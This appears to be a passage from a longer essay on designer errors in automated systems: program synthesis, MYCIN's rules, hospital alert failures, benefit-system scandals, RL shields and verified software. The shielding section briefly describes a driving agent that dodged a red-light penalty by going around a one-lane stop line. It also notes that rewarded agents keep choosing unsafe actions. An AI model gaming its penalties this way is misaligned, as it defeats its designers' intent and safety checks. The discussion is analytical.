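NOPE finds such inputs with a version of the counterexample loop. It also translates the grammar into a program whose arbitrary choices correspond to the ways of building an expression. A standard program analyser then checks whether any sequence of choices gives correct answers on all the inputs collected so far. For the four inputs above, the analyser took half a second to show that none does.

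Hu and colleagues tested NOPE on 132 problems they had deliberately made unrealizable, for instance by allowing one fewer if-then-else than the solution needs. NOPE proved 59 of them unrealizable, while existing synthesizers proved none. A successor tool in *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (2020) proved 70 of the same 132. No tool can succeed on every problem, because unrealizability is undecidable in general.

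Some unrealizable problems can't be proved unrealizable with any finite set of examples. *Automating Unrealizability Logic* (2024) describes a task of making x equal to y, with a grammar whose programs can contain any number of if-then-else choices but can set x only to constants. For any finite set of examples, some program in the grammar gets them all right by treating each as a separate case. But each program can produce only finitely many values of x, so none works for every y. Proving this requires reasoning about all the programs at once. A designer who judged the grammar by its success on examples would never see that it is inadequate.

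A proof of unrealizability also does not show the designer what to change. *Accelerating Protocol Synthesis and Detecting Unrealizability with Interpretation Reduction* (2025) distinguishes two faults in a template. Either the grammar for filling the gaps is too small, or the fixed code around the gaps is wrong and no grammar would help. On a set of 123 unrealizable problems that included both kinds, the paper's tool detected 80 within an hour each, compared with 16 for an earlier tool.

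The specification may also be the problem. *Program Synthesis for Non-Linear Real Arithmetic* (2026) gives the example of finding y, given x, such that 0.9 < x² + y² < 1. When x is 2, no real y satisfies this, so existing tools report that the problem is unrealizable and return no program. The user probably wanted a program that finds y whenever one exists, and the paper's method aims to produce one.

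### Learning the language from tasks

Another response is to let software design the DSL. In *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction* (2018), Ellis, Morales and colleagues began with general operations on lists and 109 automatically generated text-editing tasks. Their system repeatedly searches for programs that solve the tasks, turns recurring fragments of those programs into new operations, and trains a neural network to guess which operations a task needs. After three rounds, it had added about a dozen operations, including one that reduces a series of words to their initials.

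The researchers then tested the system on 108 text-editing problems from a synthesis competition, which it had not trained on. It solved 3.7% of them before learning and 74.1% afterwards. The best competitor at the time solved 82.4%, but the competition supplied a different hand-written DSL for each problem. When the researchers kept the original language and trained only the neural network, the system solved 33%, so much of the gain came from the new operations.

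People still have to judge which tasks and starting operations to use. Ellis and colleagues ask whether assembling a good set of tasks is easier than writing a DSL, and they expected some hand-engineering to continue. If the tasks are unrepresentative, the new operations will make the wrong programs short and easy to find. This is an error in soft structure, because the system keeps its original operations when it adds new ones.

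Krogmeier and Madhusudan (2025), in *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning*, argue that a good DSL must also keep wrong programs out, or at least make them longer than the right ones. In an example from their 2024 draft, a user wants a function that gives 0 for 0 and 4 for 2. If x² is shorter than 2x in the grammar, a search for the shortest fitting expression returns x². If the user meant 2x, the result is wrong for other inputs, such as 4, where x² gives 16 instead of 8. A better grammar for this user would make straight lines the shortest expressions.

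Krogmeier and Madhusudan define the design of a domain-specific language (DSL) as a problem that software can solve. The input is a set of sample tasks, each with some examples for learning and others for testing. In the resulting DSL, the shortest programs that fit a task's learning examples must also pass its tests. They prove that, for a large class of base languages, an algorithm can either find such a DSL or report that none exists.

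The guarantee covers only the sample tasks. A new task might need an operation that the algorithm excluded because it caused trouble in the samples. This exclusion would be hard structure, as if a person had written it, but nobody would have chosen to leave the operation out.

### Code from language models

Language models can write programs in general-purpose languages such as Python, which can express any function a computer can calculate. This avoids failures like the one in FlashFill, whose language could not express "ten characters after the first digit". If a model cannot write a program that passes the tests, a missing operation in the language is therefore an unlikely reason. The request may be impossible, the tests may be wrong, or the model may not be good enough.

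Krogmeier and Madhusudan recount that FlashFill's designers avoided Python because it lets a search combine functions in ways that produce undesirable programs. A language model has learned from existing code which combinations people tend to write, so it can work in the larger language without trying every combination. This learned preference replaces FlashFill's ranking and may be much better informed. For example, a model that recognises Los Angeles as a city is unlikely to stop at "Los". But the model's preferences are spread across its weights, so they are harder to inspect than FlashFill's ranking, which used a list of features its designers could read.

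Several programs can still fit an ambiguous request, and the model may choose one the user did not mean. A user could ask for several programs and compare their outputs, much as Gulwani and colleagues proposed for spreadsheets. This would help less if the model misread the request the same way each time. Weak tests are no safer than before, because a patch that deletes an untested function will pass them whether GenProg or a language model wrote it.

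## What went wrong in expert systems built from hand-written rules?

A program synthesizer searches for its own program, but an expert system follows rules that people write, so nearly all of its mistakes come from the people who write or maintain those rules or from the facts that users enter. The best-known early expert system is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis. It eventually had about 500 rules.

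### How a MYCIN rule works

If an organism has a negative Gram stain (a laboratory dye test), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, one of MYCIN's rules supports, with a strength of 0.6, the conclusion that it is *Bacteroides*. This number is a *certainty factor*. *Details of the Consultation System* explains that certainty factors run from −1 to +1 and that a rule with a factor of 0.8 offers "strongly suggestive evidence". A factor measures how much the evidence should change an expert's belief, not the probability that the conclusion is true.

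Suppose a doctor is certain about the stain and the oxygen but enters the shape with a certainty of only 0.8. MYCIN then works as follows:

1. It takes the lowest certainty among the three conditions, which is 0.8.
2. It multiplies this by the strength of the rule, giving 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
3. If a second rule supports *Bacteroides* with 0.5, it combines the two numbers x and y as x + y − xy, giving 0.48 + 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.74.
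4. If another rule has *Bacteroides* as a condition, MYCIN uses the 0.74 there. It would have treated a value of 0.2 or less as unknown.

The experts supplied the rules and their strengths, but MYCIN's builders chose the arithmetic, and it contained assumptions that no expert had stated.

### The assumption that rules stand alone

Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, worked out what the arithmetic assumes by translating it into probability. Take the ratio

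λ = P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false).

When the likelihood ratio λ is at least 1, a certainty factor can be read as 1 − 1/λ. A factor of 0.5 then means λ = 2, and a factor of 0.9 means λ = 10. MYCIN combines these two factors into 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95, which means λ = 20, so its formula multiplies the ratios. Multiplying them is correct if the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Heckerman concluded that such independence is rare in practice.

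Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died at Chernobyl. If each report has a certainty factor of 0.5, the model combines the three into 0.875. It gives the same result if all three repeat the same telephone interview, even though together they are then worth little more than one report.

In another of Heckerman's examples, new evidence moves belief in the wrong direction. Two neighbours phone a Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is sounding. Their calls support the alarm with factors of 0.5 and 0.9, which combine to 0.95. A rule that an alarm indicates a burglary, with a strength of 0.99, then puts the support for a burglary at 0.94. Holmes then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake. He should now think a burglary less likely, because the earthquake would explain the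 alarm. But the system has a rule that earthquakes cause alarms, with a strength of 0.95, so the news raises the support for an alarm to about 0.997 and the support for a burglary to about 0.99.

Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary doesn't solve the problem, because it would lower Holmes's belief in a burglary even if nobody had phoned, when the earthquake should make no difference. The accurate fix is a separate rule for every combination of observations, which means 8 rules for three yes-or-no observations and 1,024 for ten.

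Each rule in this example is reasonable by itself. The error is the assumption that a rule means the same thing whatever else is true. That assumption was much of the appeal of rules, because it let experts add them one at a time.

MYCIN's builders knew about many of these problems. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter from the project, describes one that they fixed. In the original version, eight or nine rules could raise the support for a hypothesis to 0.999. A single contrary rule with a strength of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just below the cutoff of 0.2, and MYCIN would ignore the hypothesis. This occasionally led to wrong conclusions, and around 1977 the team changed the formula so that the same evidence gave about 0.99.

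### MYCIN against the specialists

Despite these flaws, MYCIN gave good advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared it with people on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each chose a treatment based on the same written summary of the case. The tenth treatment was the one the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all ten treatments for each case, without knowing who had proposed them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

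The judges found 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, with a top score of 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN never missed a treatable organism in the ten cases, while two of the faculty specialists each missed one.

Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, but the result is strong evidence that it was about as good on this task. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its detailed rules and the fact that it never fails to check for a rare disease. The study tested MYCIN only on meningitis, and its facts came from summaries that a person had already written.

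A second experiment helps to explain how MYCIN could do so well with questionable numbers. In 1979 two members of the project reran the ten cases after rounding the certainty factors in the rules. When they rounded every factor to the nearest 0.2, MYCIN's list of likely organisms changed in three cases and its recommended treatment in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. One drug often works against many organisms, so MYCIN could choose the right drug even when it misidentified the organism. The experiment did not change the formula for combining certainty factors, so it does not show that the formula's independence assumptions were harmless. Errors in the factors would also have mattered more in a field where each diagnosis needs its own treatment.

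### Brittleness, and what experts cannot easily write down

Expert systems are often *brittle*, meaning they work well on the cases their builders had in mind and fail badly just outside them, without warning. McCarthy (1996) describes what happens when a doctor tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of the disease long before then. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. MYCIN's rules were for choosing drugs that kill organisms, and none of them covered this more urgent problem.

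Getting more rules from experts is difficult, partly because MYCIN needed rules that run from symptoms to diseases, while doctors find it easier to judge how often a disease causes a symptom. According to Heckerman, the doctors' judgments are also more stable. How strongly a headache suggests meningitis depends not only on how often meningitis causes headaches, but also on how common meningitis and all the other causes of headaches are. A rule that runs from symptom to disease can therefore become wrong during an epidemic, even though the disease still causes the symptom just as often.

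The numbers used for the strengths of the rules also mixed different kinds of judgement. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the example of *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that can infect burns. Several other organisms can too, but *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so the experts gave it extra weight to make sure MYCIN considered it. This was medically sensible, but someone who later reads the number cannot tell how much of it reflects probability and how much reflects danger.

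The same chapter reprints emails from 1976 in which the team argued over the new meningitis rules. Victor Yu, who was writing them, had given weak signs small factors such as 0.05 and 0.1, expecting them to add up. The cutoff was 0.2, so four signs worth 0.05 each, which combine to 0.185, had no effect until a fifth raised the total to 0.226. Bill Clancey objected that nobody could choose such numbers for one rule without thinking about all the others. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without damaging Yu's system, and reported a Stanford professor's warning that specialists elsewhere would disagree with Stanford's numbers.

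Even a good rule records only what to conclude. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* points out that the rules leave out their justification, which lies in a deeper understanding of the disease. Without it, the rules are hard for anyone but their author to modify safely. Hospitals can keep such rules in use for many years, so other people have to modify them.

### Hospital alerts that stop or misfire

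Modern hospital record systems contain many simple rules that remind doctors to order a test or warn them about a drug. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigated four failures of such alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. It estimated how many alerts were missing or extra by comparing each faulty period with the periods before and after it.

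| Alert | Cause | Duration | How people found it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed, but the rule kept the old one | November 2009 to February 2013 | It failed during a demonstration | 9,774 missing alerts |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident | 850 days | The researchers graphed all 201 active alerts | 176,708 missing alerts |
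| Reminders throughout the system | A software upgrade that was meant only to tidy the code | A few days | Many users complained immediately | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | An outside drug classification service failed after a restart | 19 days | Users began complaining almost immediately | 69,592 extra alerts |

The faults that produced extra alerts lasted for days or weeks, and those that suppressed alerts lasted for years. Extra alerts were easy to notice. During the faulty upgrade, for example, the system suggested mammograms and cervical smears for a healthy two-month-old boy. But a doctor who does not see a reminder has no reason to suspect that one is missing.

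The amiodarone fault was especially hard to spot because it took effect slowly. Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so their alerts continued. The alert was also only for people who had taken the drug for at least a year, so nothing changed in the first year. The number of alerts then fell gradually as new patients replaced old ones.

Someone added two conditions to the lead test rule, one for the child's sex and one for smoking status, without specifying which values should match. The system treated both conditions as false for every child, so the alert stopped. It resumed after somebody removed them. Neither change appears in the log that staff were supposed to keep, and the automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to recover the rule's history from old backup tapes. They suspect that someone had meant to edit a different rule.

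The same alert can appear many times for one patient, so the counts of missing alerts are not counts of patients. The study also doesn't report how many patients were harmed.

Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of such systems, to see whether other hospitals had similar problems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. They most often learned of malfunctions from users, which suggests that they were missing many of the silent ones. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative, and people who have had trouble with alerts may be more likely to respond. But Wright, Ai and colleagues later found similar patterns across organizations and record systems (*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*,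 2018). Recurring causes included changes to codes, software upgrades, moving rules from one system to another, and mistakes in the original design.

### How a correct rule becomes wrong

The amiodarone rule was correct when it was written and nobody edited it, but it later failed because the drug's code changed from 40 to 7099 in 2009. The perfect-learner test therefore has to apply to a particular time, since a structure that allows the intended behaviour one year may rule it out the next. Automatic checks for contradictions between rules would not have caught the problem, because the rule was still consistent with the others.

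*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine failures that involve how a patient takes a drug. One alert was meant to appear for smokers who were not taking a drug to help them quit. Its list of such drugs included varenicline, which until 2021 came only as a tablet for that purpose. Then American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The hospital's drug database automatically added the spray to the list, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it. One of the researchers discovered the problem after happening to see an advertisement for the spray on Facebook.

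Most of the other cases involve the same sort of state abstraction, where a rule treats all forms of a drug as the same. One alert prompted doctors to monitor blood levels of cyclosporine, an immunosuppressant, in patients who were only using it as eye drops. Another failed to recommend beta-blockers, a class of heart drug, for heart patients because they were using beta-blocker eye drops for glaucoma.

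Treating different forms of a drug as separate in every case would also be a mistake. One organization had set its duplicate-drug alerts to ignore pairs that patients take in different ways. This makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and a tablet containing the same drug. But the setting also turned off the warning when a doctor prescribed an injected blood thinner for someone already taking one by mouth. The designers have to decide drug by drug whether the distinction matters.

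Sometimes hospital practice changes while the rule and the codes stay the same. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at work at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Between January and June 2023, eleven of them accounted for nearly half of the times that staff dismissed an alert without acting on it. Eight of the eleven were steady, and staff dismissed them 95% of the time, compared with about 75% for the remaining alerts. The other three rose sharply during the period.

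One of those three warns staff when a patient's isolation precautions do not match the patient's infection. The number of these alerts jumped in April 2023, and they came to account for almost 10% of dismissed alerts. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no change to the software, but around that time the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. Other factors made the problem worse, mostly at one site. The alert was originally meant for infection-control administrators, and the bedside nurses who now received it felt it concerned someone else's job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing it only to the administrators, without interrupting them.

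Counting dismissals is an easy way to find alerts that annoy people, but a dismissed alert is not necessarily faulty. About half of the interruptions came from alerts with some regulatory purpose, which the hospital may have to keep. Counting dismissals also cannot find an alert that has stopped appearing, so a hospital would have to watch for unexpected falls in the number of alerts too.

Someone also needs the time and authority to change the rules. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital, where the amiodarone alert had failed. Staff there now test new alerts silently for a few weeks before doctors see them, but they seldom change or retire old ones. The one information systems employee in the study said that reviews of existing alerts had slipped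 and that changing an alert can take months. People who approve alerts described preferring too many to too few, partly because they fear blame for a missed safety problem. Only about one in twenty of those invited took part, so others at the hospital may see things differently.

### Who is liable for a flawed alert

If a faulty rule harms a patient, the doctor may be legally responsible even though somebody else wrote the rule. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022) examines the Australian law using a hypothetical case based on an American report. A drug database puts alpha-blockers, beta-blockers and drugs with both effects into three separate groups. A software engineer wrongly assumes that the beta-blocker group also includes the drugs with both effects. As a result, the software recommends a beta-blocker for a patient already taking a drug with both effects. The doctor follows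 the recommendation, and the patient dies of an overdose.

Prictor considers several possible claims:

- **The patient's family sues the doctor for negligence.** This would probably succeed. The software exists to support the doctor's judgement, and a court would be unlikely to accept complete reliance on it as competent practice.
- **The family sues the developer for negligence.** This is harder. Australian law has not established that medical software developers owe patients a duty of care, and the developer can point out that a doctor stood between the software and the patient.
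- **The family sues the developer under consumer law.** This is a clearer route, because manufacturers must compensate people whom a safety defect injures. The family would not have to prove a duty of care, but it would have to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect caused the death.
- **The doctor sues the developer.** A negligence claim looks unlikely to succeed. Consumer law offers another route, although courts accept that software will have some faults.

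Prictor's analysis leaves out the hospital's liability, which would matter a lot in a real case. It also covers only one country, and courts had decided few cases on the point. But it shows a mismatch between legal responsibility and the ability to prevent the error. The engineer could have found the mistake with a simple test, while the doctor had to catch it at the bedside. A silent failure is even harder to catch because the doctor has no bad advice to question.

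Prictor also argues that the developer would be easier to hold responsible if the software forced doctors to follow its advice. Government benefit systems have come closer to forcing an outcome, with software that stops payments or issues demands for money unless somebody intervenes.

### Colorado's mistranslated benefit rules

In September 2004 Colorado introduced a computer system to decide who was entitled to Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and other benefits. Programmers had to translate thousands of pages of law and policy into code. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that by April 2007 they had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One rule denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law. Another cut off food stamps for people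 with past drug problems, although Colorado law allowed them to receive the benefit.

Citron reports hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and payments. The intended objective was unusually clear because legislators had written it down, so anyone who compared the code with the law could have found the errors. But few people could read both, and the caseworkers who used the system saw only its decisions. Audits and lawsuits exposed many of the faults. Benefit recipients sued the state, although a contractor had built the system.

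Citron's main objection was that the programmers had in effect changed the law. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule change and invite comments, and nobody had done that for the 900 rules. She recommended that agencies publish their code and test it on sample cases with known correct answers.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013. The system compared what claimants and employers had reported and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. As a federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount,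 and could seize wages and tax refunds.

This design treated silence as evidence of intent to deceive, when often the person had probably never seen the questionnaire. MiDAS also spread an employee's earnings for a three-month period evenly over the weeks. Someone who had worked for the first half and honestly claimed benefits for the second could therefore seem to have hidden income.

Fully automatic findings continued for almost two years. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 of them, it reversed about 93%. About 40,000 people were falsely accused, including in cases where staff had played some part. The problem came to light largely through the accused and their lawyers. They sued the agency, and in federal court they also sued individual officials and the companies that had worked on the software. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state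 for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

### Robodebt's averaging error

Australia made a similar averaging error on a larger scale. Its benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office holds an annual figure. From 2015 the government used that figure to look for overpayments, and in 2016 it automated most of the process under a scheme later known as Robodebt. If a person did not supply fortnightly records, often from years earlier, the system divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

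A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose the job and earn nothing in the second half. Their actual income is A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and zero for the next 13, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

| Second half of the year | Real income | Averaged income |
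|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |

This person claimed benefits only while out of work and lawfully received A$6,500. The system calculates that A$650 was due and demands repayment of the other A$5,850.

Averaging does no harm if a person earns the same amount every fortnight. It can also give the right total when income varies. For example, someone who receives benefits all year and earns A$300 and A$900 in alternate fortnights should get A$400 and then A$100. Averaging gives A$250 each time, which adds up to the same amount. So the method could have passed many tests, but it failed for people who moved in and out of work, the group unemployment benefits are meant to support.

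The software carried out the averaging that officials had asked for, whereas Colorado's programmers had misread their instructions. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that relying on averaging might be unlawful. Members of a review tribunal ruled against debts of this kind from 2017, but the government did not appeal, and it kept raising such debts. It stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt only in November 2019, when it conceded a court case that Deanna Amato had brought with the help of legal aid lawyers.

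By then, according to a 2021 Federal Court judgment, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to repay what it had collected, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in a class action. In 2025, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It placed most of the blame on ministers and senior officials and criticised several by name. In a sealed chapter, it referred some people for possible civil or criminal proceedings. In 2024, the body that oversees the public service found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

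## Do shields and formal proofs remove the designer's error?

Most of the faulty benefit rules were discovered only after they had harmed people. Formal methods can rule out some failures beforehand by proving mathematically that a system will never break a stated rule. One such method for a learning agent is a shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions.

### How a shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield in four steps:

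1. The designer writes the safety rule in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about time. G means "always", so G(level < 100) requires the water in a tank to stay below 100 litres at every moment.
2. The designer writes an abstract model of the environment, which lists the possible responses to each action. The model can be crude and needs no probabilities, but it must include every response that could really happen.
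3. An algorithm combines the rule and the model into a game. The agent chooses actions, and an imaginary opponent chooses among the responses in the model. The opponent wins if the agent ever breaks the rule. The algorithm finds all the states from which the agent can hold out however long the game lasts.
4. While the agent runs, the shield blocks any action that could take it out of those states.

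If the agent starts in a state where the opponent can force a win, no shield exists, just as no program exists for an unrealizable synthesis problem.

Solving the game lets the shield act early. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. If the valve opened at 94 litres and nobody used any water, 6 litres could flow in and fill the tank. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres. For a similar reason, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. Between those limits, the agent can learn which water levels save energy.

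A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. If the agent gets the reward for the replacement, it has no reason to stop choosing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training to protect people from what the agent has learned.

### A missing fact in the model

A robot stands on one of five squares in a row. Square 5 is a pit, and the rule is that the robot must never enter it. On each turn the robot moves left, stays or moves right, and then a gust of wind may push it one square to the right.

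If the robot is on square 4, it has to move left, and at worst the wind pushes it back to 4. On square 3 it can move left or stay, but if it moved right, a gust could push it into the pit. A shield that enforces these limits keeps the robot out of the pit whatever it has learned, even if its reward function rewards it for jumping in.

Now suppose that square 4 is wet, so a robot that tries to leave it sometimes slips and stays where it is. This changes the safe moves on other squares too:

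| Square | Safe moves if the floor is dry | Safe moves if square 4 is wet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any |
| 2 | Any | Left or stay |
| 3 | Left or stay | Left |
| 4 | Left | None |

If the designer left the wet patch out of the model, the shield still allows all the dry-floor moves. Say the robot slips one time in ten and a gust comes on half of all turns. Each turn on square 4 then carries a 5% risk of ending in the pit. If the robot earns reward for being on square 4, it will go there often. After 20 turns there, it has a 64% chance of having fallen into the pit, even though the shield allowed every move it made.

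The agent is therefore guaranteed never to do what the designer wanted to prevent, provided that the model includes every response the environment can give and the rule expresses what the designer meant.

Alshiekh and colleagues write the condition about the model into the game. The shield only has to work where the model holds, so they count any response outside the model as a win for the agent. Once their shield observes such a response, it stops blocking any actions.

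The rule can also be wrong even when the model is accurate. The Tartu driving agent avoided a red-light penalty by driving around a stop line that covered only one lane. A shield with the rule "never cross this line on red" would have allowed this.

A shield can therefore remove much of the danger from learned misalignment, at least for the behaviour its rule covers. It doesn't remove designer misspecification, because the designer writes both the rule and the model.

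### Checking the advice of ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that gives pilots advice such as "climb" or "descend" when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and assigned costs to outcomes such as collisions and unnecessary alerts. An optimiser then computed a table of the advice with the lowest expected cost. This optimiser is close to a perfect learner, so most bad advice would have to come from the model, the costs or the spacing of the table's entries.

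The table is too large to check entry by entry. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), it has 29,212,664 regions in five dimensions, which give rise to at least half a trillion cases. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues therefore started by working out when a piece of advice is safe, whatever the table recommends. They drew a safety zone shaped like a hockey puck and counted it as a collision if the other aircraft came inside. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of their theorem, here with L for its condition on the advice:

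(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

L is true if following the current advice would keep the aircraft apart without any further advice, and "init" stands for simple starting conditions. The part in square brackets can repeat any number of times. In each cycle, the system either issues new advice that also satisfies L or leaves the old advice in place ("skip"), and then the pilot accelerates and the aircraft move. The theorem is that if L holds at the start, no collision ever happens ("nocol").

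The theorem also relies on assumptions about the pilot, such as reaction time. Suppose two aircraft at the same height will meet in 20 seconds and need to be 100 feet apart vertically. One pilot receives an instruction to climb at 25 feet per second, and the aircraft can increase its vertical speed by 8 feet per second every second. If the pilot reacts after 5 seconds, the aircraft will be about 336 feet higher than the other when they meet. If the pilot takes 15 seconds, it will be only 86 feet higher, which is too close.

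The gap also depends on the other pilot. If the first pilot reacts after 5 seconds but the other aircraft has been climbing at 15 feet per second, the gap is only 36 feet. The 2021 paper therefore models an encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently.

Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with an actual version of the table and found situations in which its advice conflicted with the theorem. The aircraft would not necessarily have collided in these situations, because L requires the advice to be sufficient by itself, whereas the real system can issue new advice as the encounter develops. The optimiser also minimises the average cost, so its advice may allow a rare danger to avoid many needless alerts, while the theorem covers the worst case. Someone who understands aviation has to decide which conflicts are faults. Jeannin and colleagues worked closely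 with the development team, so the team could consider the conflicts while it was still changing the system.

This kind of check is useful because it compares two models that different people wrote for different purposes. It can still miss an error in the designers' model if the model behind the proof contains the same error. The original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method that automatically derives one of the proof's main parts, an explicit formula for the safe region.

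### Watching for a wrong model

Nathan Fulton and André Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018) deals with wrong models by adding a monitor that checks whether events still fit the model behind the proof. While they do, the agent may take only actions that the proof covers. If they stop fitting, the agent sets efficiency aside and tries to learn how to return to situations that the model describes. In a 2019 paper, Fulton and Platzer gave the agent several models and let it discard those that its observations contradicted, so the guarantee requires only one of the models to be accurate.

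A monitor can detect a wrong model only from its effects, and the warning may come too late. In the grid example, a robot that slips and stays on square 4 looks just like one that moved left before the wind pushed it back. That result fits the dry-floor model, so the monitor raises no alarm. The first observation that contradicts the model is the robot's fall into the pit. A sensor for wind or wet floors would help, but the designer would have to think of adding it. Even when an alarm comes in time, the proof no longer guarantees that the agent's next actions are safe.

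More recent work replaces some of the hand-written model with data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a set of plausible models from samples instead of a single best estimate, and builds the shield from that set. In one version, the designer specifies which responses are possible. In another, the method also learns which responses are possible, but the designer must supply a minimum probability for any response that can occur.

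If the designer sets that minimum at 5%, a possible response has less than a 1% chance of never appearing in 90 tries, so it seems reasonable to rule out a response that has not appeared. But a slip that happens once in a thousand tries has a 91% chance of not appearing in those 90, and it would then be wrongly ruled out. In the grid example, someone also has to send the robot onto square 4 to collect the samples.

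*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the model and the shield during training, by default every 1,000 episodes. It compares this method with an "oracle" shield built from the true model, which the researchers expected to outperform every other method. The learned shield has little data at the start, when the agent is also least competent.

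*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model from the simulator, so the user doesn't have to write or inspect it. This avoids mistakes in copying the simulator's rules by hand. But if the simulator has no wet floors, the shield will not account for them.

### Bugs in verified software

Software might seem easier to prove safe than a robot or an aircraft, because a program's text determines much of what it does. But programs also depend on networks, disks and other programs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Each came with a proof that a computer had checked. The researchers found 16 bugs:

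| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | After the researchers disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, the program still passed verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, a build tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |

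None of the bugs was in the protocols by which the computers agree on the data, which are hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Users and developers had reported 12 such bugs in four unverified systems within a year. The systems differ too much to compare the numbers directly, but the proofs seem to have worked where they applied.

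Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A verified part can break a verified property only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier contains a matching mistake that hides it. In the unverified code around it, a single mistake is enough.

One of the 11 connection bugs shows that code taken directly from a verified program can still crash. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of the memory it uses to track function calls and crashed. The code would have computed the right answer with enough memory, which the proof assumed it had.

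The developers did not accept that the missing requirement about duplicates was a bug. They said they had known about it and did not think *linearizability*, the property they set out to prove, required the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect this. Users would probably agree if a repeated request made a bank transfer go through twice, but a prover cannot determine how linearizability should be defined.

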